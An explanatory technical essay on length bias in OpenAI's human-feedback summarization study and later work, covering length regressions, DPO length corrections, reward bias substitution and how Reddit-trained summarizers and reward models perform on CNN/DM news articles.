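OpenAI's labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reported that its optimized models adapted by writing up to the length limit. Length alone may therefore account for some of the 6.7B human-feedback model's 70% win rate.

In the beach-date example, the poster's summary has 21 words and the human-feedback model's has 28. The seven extra words are the last two sentences, "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!" Only the first of these tells the reader something about the post, but both add to the word count, which is why it is hard to decide how much of a preference for longer summaries to correct for.

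Labelers had to value both brevity and a full account of the post, and the only fixed rule was the 48-token limit. Stiennon and colleagues treated the trade-off between brevity and completeness within that limit as partly arbitrary, and reported results with and without a correction for length.

### The length regression

The team used logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how several factors change the odds of an outcome. It fitted the regression to its human comparisons with two inputs, the identity of the policies that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio between the summaries' lengths. If p is the probability that a labeler prefers policy A's summary to policy B's, the model is

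$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = q_A - q_B + c\,\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Here q is a quality score for each policy, L is the length of a summary, and c measures how strongly length affects labelers' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for length. After fitting it, the team set the log of the length ratio to zero to predict the win rate for two summaries of equal length.

Controlling for length lowered the 6.7B human-feedback model's win rate against the posters' summaries from about 70% to about 65%. These percentages correspond to log odds of 0.85 and 0.62, so length accounts for 0.23. If, for illustration, the model's summaries were 25% longer than the posters', the natural log of the length ratio would be 0.22, and c would be 0.23/0.22, or about 1.

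When c is 1, the odds of winning are proportional to length. A policy whose summaries were 25% longer than those of an equally good rival would win at odds of 1.25 to 1, or 56% of the time. If its summaries were twice as long, it would win 67% of the time. If the model's summaries were actually 40% longer than the posters', c would be only about 0.7. The regression estimates c from the comparisons, so the 65% doesn't depend on the illustrative figure.

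Length explains roughly a quarter of the model's lead over the posters, since controlling for it removes 5 of the 20 points above an even split. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it explains about a third of the lead over the supervised model of the same size. The supervised model's summaries were therefore probably even shorter than the posters', and they did worse partly because these labelers preferred longer summaries.

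The team also plotted win rates by summary length, and the 6.7B human-feedback model did better than both the supervised model and the posters' own summaries at every length examined. This supports the regression result without relying on a single formula for the effect of length. Together, the two results make it unlikely that the model won only by writing longer summaries.

### What the correction assumes

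The regression uses the same length coefficient, c, for every policy, but ten extra words from a good summarizer are probably worth more than ten from a poor one. When the team later estimated the effect of length separately for each model, using news summaries, the estimates differed several-fold. A single coefficient could therefore correct too much for some policies and too little for others.

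The method also needs policies whose summaries overlap in length. If one policy always wrote 45 tokens and another always wrote 25, they could never be compared at equal length, and the answer would depend entirely on the formula. This was one reason the team kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

A harder problem is that a summary can be longer because it is better. Coverage, the rated quality that improved most, usually takes more words. Setting the lengths equal removes the benefit of padding, but also that of including an important fact the poster's own summary left out, so the 65% is not simply a corrected win rate. Someone who wants the best summary that fits in 48 tokens has good reason to use the 70%, while someone who wants to keep summaries as short as possible should care more about the 65%.

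The team's editing test suggests that the labelers often had good reasons for wanting longer summaries. When asked to improve existing summaries with small edits, they mostly made the summaries longer. The published averages imply that about three-quarters of the edits added length and the rest removed it.

### The reward model's own preference for length

The same test shows how length affected the reward models' preferences. The table, based on the paper's appendix, gives the share of edits that each reward model, or a second group of labelers, preferred to the original summary.

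| Effect of the edit | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Other labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The main text gives slightly different figures for edits that shortened a summary, 62.6% for the 6.7B reward model and 76.4% for people. By either set of figures, the reward model accepted these edits less often than people did, by 10 to 14 percentage points, but it accepted lengthening edits about as often. It also agreed with individual labelers less often on shortening edits (65.5%) than on lengthening edits (80.2%).

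People also accepted fewer of the shortening edits, so the reward model may have learned part of its bias from them. But their preference for length can't explain why the model accepted good shortening edits so much less often than people did.

Another check is how often labelers and reward models preferred the longer of two summaries by the same policy:

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Labelers | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
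|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 54.4% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| 6.7B supervised | 56.9% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| 6.7B human feedback | 55.8% | 62.0% | 59.8% |

In the last two rows, the reward models chose the longer summary more often than labelers did. This is weaker evidence of an exaggerated preference for length than the edits are. Labelers make random mistakes, which pull their figures toward 50%, while a reward model always gives the same summary the same score. A reward model could therefore favor longer summaries more consistently than individual labelers do without giving length more weight than they do on average.

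Even a small preference for length matters once PPO optimizes for it, because adding words is one of the easiest changes a policy can make and works on almost every post. In this study the 48-token limit kept the damage small. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) illustrates what can happen when a model can write longer answers. It reports that training Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, against a reward model with GRPO increased the average answer on a standard set of difficult questions from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the rewards to discourage unnecessary length ended at 1,178 tokens, while its score on the same questions rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the improvement evidently didn't require longer answers.

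### Relative length in the reproduction

Huang and colleagues also had to account for length when they reproduced the study, because their PPO models generally wrote longer summaries than their supervised ones. They plotted each model's win rate against the logarithm of the ratio between the length of its summary and the length of the poster's own summary. At the 6.9B size, the PPO model had a higher win rate than the supervised model at every relative length.

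The PPO model's win rate also rose with the length of its summary relative to the poster's. Huang and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5, which judged the summaries, may simply favor longer text, or that longer summaries may serve readers better. The plot can't separate these explanations, and because it uses relative length, there is a third. The model's summary can be relatively long because the poster's was unusually short. If posters' short summaries tend to be worse, the model will win more often on those posts even if the judge ignores length.

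This affects the comparison between PPO and supervised training less, because both models' summaries are measured against those of the same posters. The result of that comparison agrees with OpenAI's finding, and it comes from different models and a different judge.

### Length without a reward model

DPO also leads to longer summaries, even though it has no separate reward model that could favor them. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8B Pythia model on OpenAI's comparisons. The preferred summaries in the data averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. The DPO models wrote much longer summaries than either group, and a weaker KL penalty made the summaries even longer.

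Park and colleagues corrected this by adding a cost of α per token to the goal that DPO starts from. Repeating the derivation with this cost gives the usual loss with one more term:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha\,(L_{\text{chosen}} - L_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two summaries' implied rewards, as in ordinary DPO.

The new term does a similar job to the one in OpenAI's regression. If the chosen summary is longer, length already explains part of the labeler's choice, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. With α at 0.05, one of the values used for Reddit, a ten-token difference adds or subtracts 0.5. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. The corrected version gives 0.38 to a pair whose chosen summary is ten tokens longer, and 0.62 to one whose chosen summary is ten tokens shorter.

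The correction made the summaries much shorter. GPT-4 preferred them slightly less often than before, but the drop was not statistically significant, even though GPT-4 is known to favor longer text. With a weak KL penalty, the corrected models wrote summaries about as short as those of an ordinary DPO model with a strong penalty, and their win rates were close to 15% higher. The corrected models had also moved further from the supervised model. A strong KL penalty keeps summaries short, but it seems to prevent useful changes as well as padding.

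Park and colleagues then examined the implied reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the original comparisons, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on text that the trained policies wrote. Checking for length bias only in the original comparisons would therefore have missed most of it.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, traced part of the problem to the DPO loss, which adds up a log ratio for every token, so a longer summary contributes more terms. Suppose training has raised the log probability of every token by 0.1 in a chosen summary of 40 tokens and a rejected one of 30. The totals are 4 and 3, so the chosen summary appears to be ahead even though the gain per token is the same. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, randomly picks the same number of tokens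 from each summary, here 30, which makes the totals equal.

To test the explanation, they trained a 13B model on general instructions, using only pairs in which the chosen answer was shorter. With ordinary DPO, its average score on five benchmarks was 40.6, compared with 52.0 after training on the full dataset. Training on the same short-answer pairs with SamPO gave 49.7. This supports the idea that DPO's loss handles short preferred answers badly, though selecting pairs by length may also have changed the kind of answers they contained.

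The results on Reddit posts are less tidy. GPT-4 compared summaries from several 2.8B models with those of the supervised model they started from, using 256 posts:

| Training method | Win rate against the supervised model | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, which averages log probabilities over tokens | 33% | 32 |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' length term | 58% | 47 |
| DPO | 61% | 54 |
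| SamPO | 66% | 70 |
| DPO with an updated reference model | 74% | 67 |
| SamPO with an updated reference model | 74% | 50 |

Plain SamPO produced the longest summaries, so on this task it did not fix the problem it was designed for. The better evidence for it is in the last two rows, where the reference model, which DPO normally keeps fixed, was updated during training. There SamPO matched DPO's win rate with about a quarter fewer tokens. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the gap between plain DPO and plain SamPO could be chance.

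SimPO overcorrected for length and cut words that readers needed. Some of its summaries left out the subject of the sentence or were ungrammatical, and GPT-4 preferred the supervised model's summaries twice as often.

### Corrections that overshoot

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length by carefully choosing their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a solution can become longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

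None of the five models passed. An older model usually chose the correct answers when they were padded but did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one, apparently because their developers had trained them to penalize length.

Fein and colleagues proposed a repair that needs no retraining. They averaged the reward model's hidden states for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the hidden state for a new answer, they replaced h with

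$$h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

before computing the reward. This greatly reduced the gap between padded and concise answers, in whichever direction it ran, without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. Mathematics suits this test because padding can't make a correct answer more correct. A Reddit summary with more words may really be better, so removing everything associated with length could also remove credit for coverage.

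### Corrections that create another bias

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, an overlapping team, found that a length correction can shorten answers as intended and still make the model worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a modern reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

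| Result | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers but became more confident and much less accurate. Without it, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those questions and the length of the answers would have considered the correction a success.

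Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty redirected optimization from length to confidence. Phrases that express doubt make an answer longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so removing those phrases reduces the penalty and tends to raise the score. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the large loss of accuracy, which may have further causes. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be quite different with others.

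They also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length after training. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to different prompts. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, and among those, the four newest reward models favored shorter answers after the adjustment. In three of them, the new bias was stronger than the original. The linear repair by Fein and colleagues did better, but it too seemed to lower the quality of the selected answers with one of the five reward models.

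Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published reward corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another. They proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't settle this in general, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after optimization. They recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, then measuring accuracy and changes in length, confidence and flattery.

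OpenAI's regression avoids this danger because the team applied it to the win rates only after training. Its estimate of how much length contributed can be wrong, but it can't push the policy toward a new fault. It also doesn't shorten the summaries. A team that wants shorter ones has to change the limit, the labelers' instructions or the reward, and then have people check the new summaries for coverage and accuracy.

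## Testing on news articles without further training

Stiennon and colleagues tested their models, which were trained only on Reddit posts, on CNN/DM, the news dataset they had decided not to train on. They wanted to find out whether the models had learned to write good summaries in general or only of the kinds of posts they had seen in training, such as those about relationship problems.

OpenAI tested the summarizer and the reward model separately on news articles. The summarizer does not use the reward model after training, so it could write good news summaries even if the reward model did not judge such summaries as people do. The reverse is also possible.

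The models' pretraining data included news articles, but as OpenAI pointed out, all the human comparisons and reinforcement learning used Reddit posts.

### Setting up the test

The Reddit-trained models received the text of an article followed by "TL;DR:". They could read at most 512 tokens of the article, while the models trained or prompted for news could read up to 1,999. The articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts, so the Reddit-trained models must often have missed the end. This probably did limited harm, because journalists usually put the main points first.

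Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between two. The Reddit-trained models wrote summaries with about half as many tokens as those from the news-trained models. The two groups overlapped little in length, so direct comparisons would have been hard to interpret.

The researchers also told labelers to care less about how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the reference summaries in CNN/DM began as bullet points. The instructions also gave less weight to whether a summary matched the article's intent, which had mattered for posts that asked for advice. Some models' output had unusual capitalization, so the team converted every summary to lower case and restored the capitals with simple rules.

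### How people rated the summaries

The last column of the table shows how much a summary's rating tended to rise with each extra 100 characters, estimated separately for each source.

| Source of the summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating | Rise per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B pretrained | 141 | 4.11 | 0.63 |
| 6.7B pretrained | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| 1.3B supervised on Reddit | 138 | 4.26 | 0.68 |
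| 6.7B supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| 1.3B human feedback on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| 6.7B human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| 6.7B supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

Supervised training on Reddit posts had little effect on the ratings of news summaries. Compared with the pretrained models, it raised the rating by 0.15 at 1.3B parameters and lowered it by 0.19 at 6.7B. The pretrained models had an advantage, because their prompts included sample news articles with good summaries. Further training with human feedback raised the rating by 0.60 at 1.3B and 0.84 at 6.7B, even though that feedback was also on summaries of Reddit posts.

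The 6.7B human-feedback model came within 0.15 points of a model of the same size trained on news, and its summaries were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that it had learned something about summarizing that was not specific to Reddit.

Copying does not explain the 6.7B human-feedback model's ratings. About 51% of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the same order in the article, compared with 57% for the Reddit supervised model of the same size, 69% for T5 and 76% for the pretrained model. The reference summaries had the lowest share, at 37%. Copying is harder to rule out for the 1.3B human-feedback model, which copied somewhat more than its supervised counterpart.

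Two randomly chosen articles show how the summaries differed. In the first, a Dutch company hires pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. The reference summary describes what the robots are made of and who created them, but leaves out the company and the event. A labeler gave it a 3. The news-trained supervised model's summary also left them out and got a 4. The 6.7B human-feedback model's summary covered the main story in one sentence and got a 5.

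In the second article, an airline removes a family from a plane because of their crying toddler. The 1.3B human-feedback model wrote that the incident was "later determined to have been justified", and scored 3. The 6.7B model correctly attributed this view to the airline, and scored 6. The news-trained model gave a fuller account and scored 7.

### Would longer summaries have done better?

Stiennon and colleagues suggested that their human-feedback models would have earned higher ratings with longer summaries. They had corrected for length on Reddit with a logistic regression, and for news they used a linear one that predicts the rating. For the 6.7B model, the predicted rating at the references' average length is

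$$5.25 + 0.87 \times \frac{314 - 175}{100} \approx 6.5$$

This would put the model well above the references and T5, and even above lead-3.

The estimate is not reliable, because it extrapolates the regression far beyond the data. The lengths of the model's summaries had a standard deviation of 30 characters, so 314 characters is more than four and a half standard deviations above the average. The model had learned to write at most 48 tokens, and it is unknown what it would have added in longer summaries. At lead-3's length of 475 characters, the same formula gives a score of 7.9, above the scale's maximum of 7.

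The benefit of extra length also seems to shrink as summaries get longer. Another 100 characters added only 0.14 to 0.37 points for the four sources whose summaries averaged 300 characters or more. If the human-feedback model gained 0.30 points per 100 characters, as T5 did, it would score about 5.7 at the references' length, slightly above the references and below T5.

Shortening the other summaries to 175 characters is a safer calculation, because their lengths varied much more. That length is within 1.5 standard deviations of the average for all three sources in the table below.

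| Source of the summaries | Estimated rating at 175 characters |
|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised on news | 4.94 |
| 6.7B human feedback on Reddit | 5.25 (actual average) |
| Reference summaries | 5.35 |
| T5 | 5.50 |

By this estimate, the Reddit-trained model does better than the news-trained model of the same size, but not quite as well as the references or T5. This fits the paper's abstract, where Stiennon and colleagues call the model's news summaries "nearly as good as the human reference".

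OpenAI's blog post makes a stronger claim than the paper, saying that labelers rated the model's summaries higher than the references when length was controlled. This is true if the calculation estimates ratings for longer model summaries, using the steep rate at which their ratings rise with length, but not if it estimates ratings for shorter references, so the paper's more cautious wording is better supported.

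### Why the first three sentences beat the references

Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article, had the highest rating, partly because its summaries were about 50% longer than the references. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for this difference in length, its predicted rating fell from 6.23 to 5.68, still slightly above the references' 5.54.

The result could have meant that the labelers favored copied text, as those in the 2019 study did. To check, the researchers looked at a sample of 143 articles for which labelers had rated both summaries. Lead-3 scored higher by three points or more in 20 cases, and the reference scored higher by a similar margin in 7. They read the labelers' explanations for the 20 cases and found them reasonable.

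Most of these 20 references had at least one of two faults:

- Thirteen left out a key point of the article. CNN/DM's references come from the highlights on the news sites, and editors often wrote those for readers who had already seen the headline. The dataset doesn't include the headlines.
- Ten contained information that was not in the article. The highlights may have been accurate, but a labeler with only the article had to treat the extra information as made up.

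Leaving out the 20 cases would have raised the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, most of the 0.69-point gap in average ratings. This adjustment favors the references too much, because it keeps the seven cases in which lead-3 scored far below the reference. Still, a small share of very poor references accounts for much of the result.

The references are therefore a weak standard, as they were on Reddit. A model that imitated them perfectly would get lower ratings than a program that copies three sentences from the article. A model trained on them can also learn their faults, as the robot article suggests. T5 did better than the references it had learned from, perhaps because their errors vary from article to article and T5 avoided many of them by searching for a likely summary.

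### Whether the Reddit reward model can judge news

The team tested the reward models on pairs of news summaries written by the 6.7B model trained on news. They measured how often various judges and simple rules agreed with a labeler's choice.

| Judge or rule | Agreement with a labeler |
|---|---|
| Another labeler | 66.9% ± 4.3 |
| 6.7B reward model | 66.5% ± 1.3 |
| 1.3B reward model | 64.8% ± 1.4 |
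| Choose the longer summary | 62.4% ± 1.4 |
| ROUGE | 55.2% ± 1.4 |
| Choose the summary that copies more | 49.6% ± 1.4 |
| Log probability, 6.7B supervised model | 47.6% ± 1.4 |
| Log probability, 1.3B supervised model | 45.7% ± 1.4 |

The larger reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did, although it had learned only from Reddit. The agreement rate between labelers has a standard error of more than four points, so this doesn't prove that the model was equally good.

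The table comes from the paper's appendix and lists 64.8% for the 1.3B reward model. The main text lists 62.4%, which is the appendix's figure for choosing the longer summary, so someone may have copied it from the wrong column.

Length also predicted choices well on news, which is a reason for caution. On Reddit, the 6.7B reward model predicted choices between summaries from the 6.7B supervised model almost 13 points better than length did. Its lead over length on news was only about four points.

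A rough calculation can show whether the reward model did more than favor long summaries. It chose the longer summary 64.7% of the time, and labelers did so 62.4% of the time. If a shared liking for length were the only thing connecting their choices, they would agree with probability

$$0.647 \times 0.624 + 0.353 \times 0.376 \approx 0.54$$

The actual agreement was 66.5%, so the reward model must have detected other qualities that people cared about.

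With a reward model that works on news, a team could train a summarizer on news articles without collecting new comparisons. Agreement with human judgments of ordinary summaries is not enough to show that this would be safe. The Reddit reward model undervalued edits that shortened a summary, and a news summarizer allowed to write more than 48 tokens could gain more reward from unnecessary length.

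### Later tests of reward models

Huang and colleagues also tested the reward models from their 2024 reproduction on OpenAI's news comparisons:

| Reward model | Accuracy on Reddit | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% |

The researchers called the news results very encouraging. The inputs could be about three times as long as those in training, yet accuracy was nearly the same and again rose with model size. The larger models were also more consistent across the three batches of news comparisons. The 1B model's accuracy ranged from 56% to 77%, while the 6.9B model's ranged from 67% to 72%.

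Switching to news may still reduce performance despite the near-equal percentages, because the Reddit comparisons may have been harder. The Reddit validation set has 241 different pairings of summary sources, while the news set has only seven.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared an explicit reward model with the implicit reward from DPO. They trained both on Reddit comparisons, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the explicit reward model was more accurate.

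The group found the same pattern when the data changed in other ways. Across five kinds of change, the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate than the explicit model, and 7% less accurate at worst. When the researchers trained on three chat and instruction datasets, neither method had a clear advantage on the same kind of data, but the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the tests on unfamiliar data. Huang and colleagues had found the implicit reward less accurate even on Reddit, so news may not be the only source of the difference. Both results favor a separate reward model for judging new kinds of text.

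### Later tests of summarizers

A model can summarize news well even if its implicit reward is less accurate. "Direct Preference Optimization" tested GPT-J models trained on Reddit by having GPT-4 compare their news summaries with the references. DPO's summaries won 36% of the time and PPO's won 26%, or 31% and 23% at a slightly higher temperature. The paper presents this as early evidence that DPO could generalize about as well as PPO, even though DPO had not used the extra Reddit posts without comparisons that PPO used.

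Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, got the opposite order. They were testing a change to PPO in which the policy often starts partway through a human-written summary and completes it, instead of always starting from the beginning. They wanted to check that this practice didn't tie the model too closely to Reddit. All their models were versions of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was the judge:

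| Training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit | 31.6% | not reported |
| Supervised on news | not reported | 10.5% |
| DPO on Reddit | 52.6% | 6.0% |
| PPO on Reddit | 62.3% | 8.5% |
| The new method on Reddit | 70.2% | 12.0% |

The new method scored 1.5 points higher on news than the model trained on news, but a gap that small could easily be chance. If the researchers used 600 articles, the same as the number of posts in their Reddit test, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points.

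The low win rates are harder to explain. Even the model trained to imitate the references lost to them about nine times out of ten, whereas OpenAI's labelers rated such a model almost as highly as the references. Model size may be one reason, as the Pythia model was less than half the size of OpenAI's. GPT-4 may also have judged the summaries more strictly than the labelers did, or just by different standards. Since every model did poorly on this test, PPO's 8.5% win rate is not evidence that training on Reddit fails on news.

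### The 2026 study of changing domains

The broadest later test is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two newer models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. They then had GPT-5-nano compare the models' summaries with the references. For Llama, the win rates were:

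| Training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Supervised on news | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |

The three methods that used comparisons have almost the same win rate on news, so a team that only needs news summaries would have little reason to prefer one of them on these numbers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specializes too much in Reddit, because the gap between the two columns is 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO. But the gaps differ mainly because the methods' Reddit results vary so much. PPO did worse on Reddit than the supervised model, which the researchers attribute partly to unstable training.

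The table supports OpenAI's original finding. Training on Reddit comparisons raised Llama's win rate on news to at least 22 points above that of supervised training on Reddit, and slightly above that of supervised training on news. OLMo gained only a few points. It won 41.7% of the time on news after PPO and 42.8% after GRPO, compared with 39.0% after supervised training on Reddit, 38.2% after supervised training on news, and 39.1% after pretraining alone. How much human feedback helps on news therefore depends heavily on the model.

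### How far the studies agree

The win rates for the same two methods vary enormously between studies:

| Model trained on Reddit | Judge | PPO's win rate on news | DPO's win rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | GPT-4 | 26% | 36% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | GPT-4 | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | GPT-5-nano | 59.7% | 58.1% |

DPO was clearly ahead in one study and slightly behind in the other two, so these results don't establish which method transfers better to news articles. The models, training settings, prompts and judges all differed between the studies, and no study varied just one of these. Two of the studies used GPT-4 as the judge, so a change of judge can't explain all the variation.

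People rated the news summaries in OpenAI's study, but all three later tests relied on AI judges. Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's judgments with those of human annotators, but on answers to questions, not summaries. They found agreement of 62% to 80%, about the same as between the annotators. An AI judge that missed invented facts, or gave more credit for length than people do, could produce quite different win rates from human raters.

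The studies agree better on how Reddit-trained models compare with news-trained ones. OpenAI, Chang and colleagues, and Karouzos and colleagues each tested a model trained with reinforcement learning on Reddit comparisons against one trained with supervised learning on news. In all three studies, the Reddit-trained model did about as well or somewhat better, partly because the news reference summaries are poor and a model gains little from imitating them.

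### Adapting to news without news comparisons

Karouzos and colleagues tested two ways to use news articles when a team has plenty of them but no human comparisons of news summaries. The simpler one adds the articles and their reference summaries to the supervised stage, then trains on the Reddit comparisons as before. With DPO, this raised Llama's win rate on news from 58.1% to 68.5%.

In the other method, a larger model acts as a teacher and summarizes each news article. Training treats the teacher's summary as preferred and the reference summary as rejected. Supervised training on the teacher's summaries alone gave Llama a win rate of 83.4% on news, and a tenth of the data gave 83.7%. When the teacher summarized Reddit posts instead, the win rate on news was only 44.2%, so most of the benefit came from using news articles.

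These high win rates came with much less variety. The researchers measured variety using a procedure from Kirk and colleagues' 2024 work on RLHF, sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and calculating how different in meaning the summaries of one text were. Supervised training on Reddit gave a score of 0.46, and DPO on Reddit gave 0.24. With the teacher's data, DPO and similar methods scored only 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25.

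A user normally needs only one summary of an article, so low variety among summaries of the same article is not necessarily a fault. But summaries of different articles also became alike. Those of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses" and continued similarly. Phrases from this template appeared in about 10% of the summaries, close to the teacher's rate, but in only about 0.2% of the references and of the summaries from Reddit-trained models. The AI judge was given one article at a time, so it could not detect the repetition, though someone reading a page of these summaries probably would.
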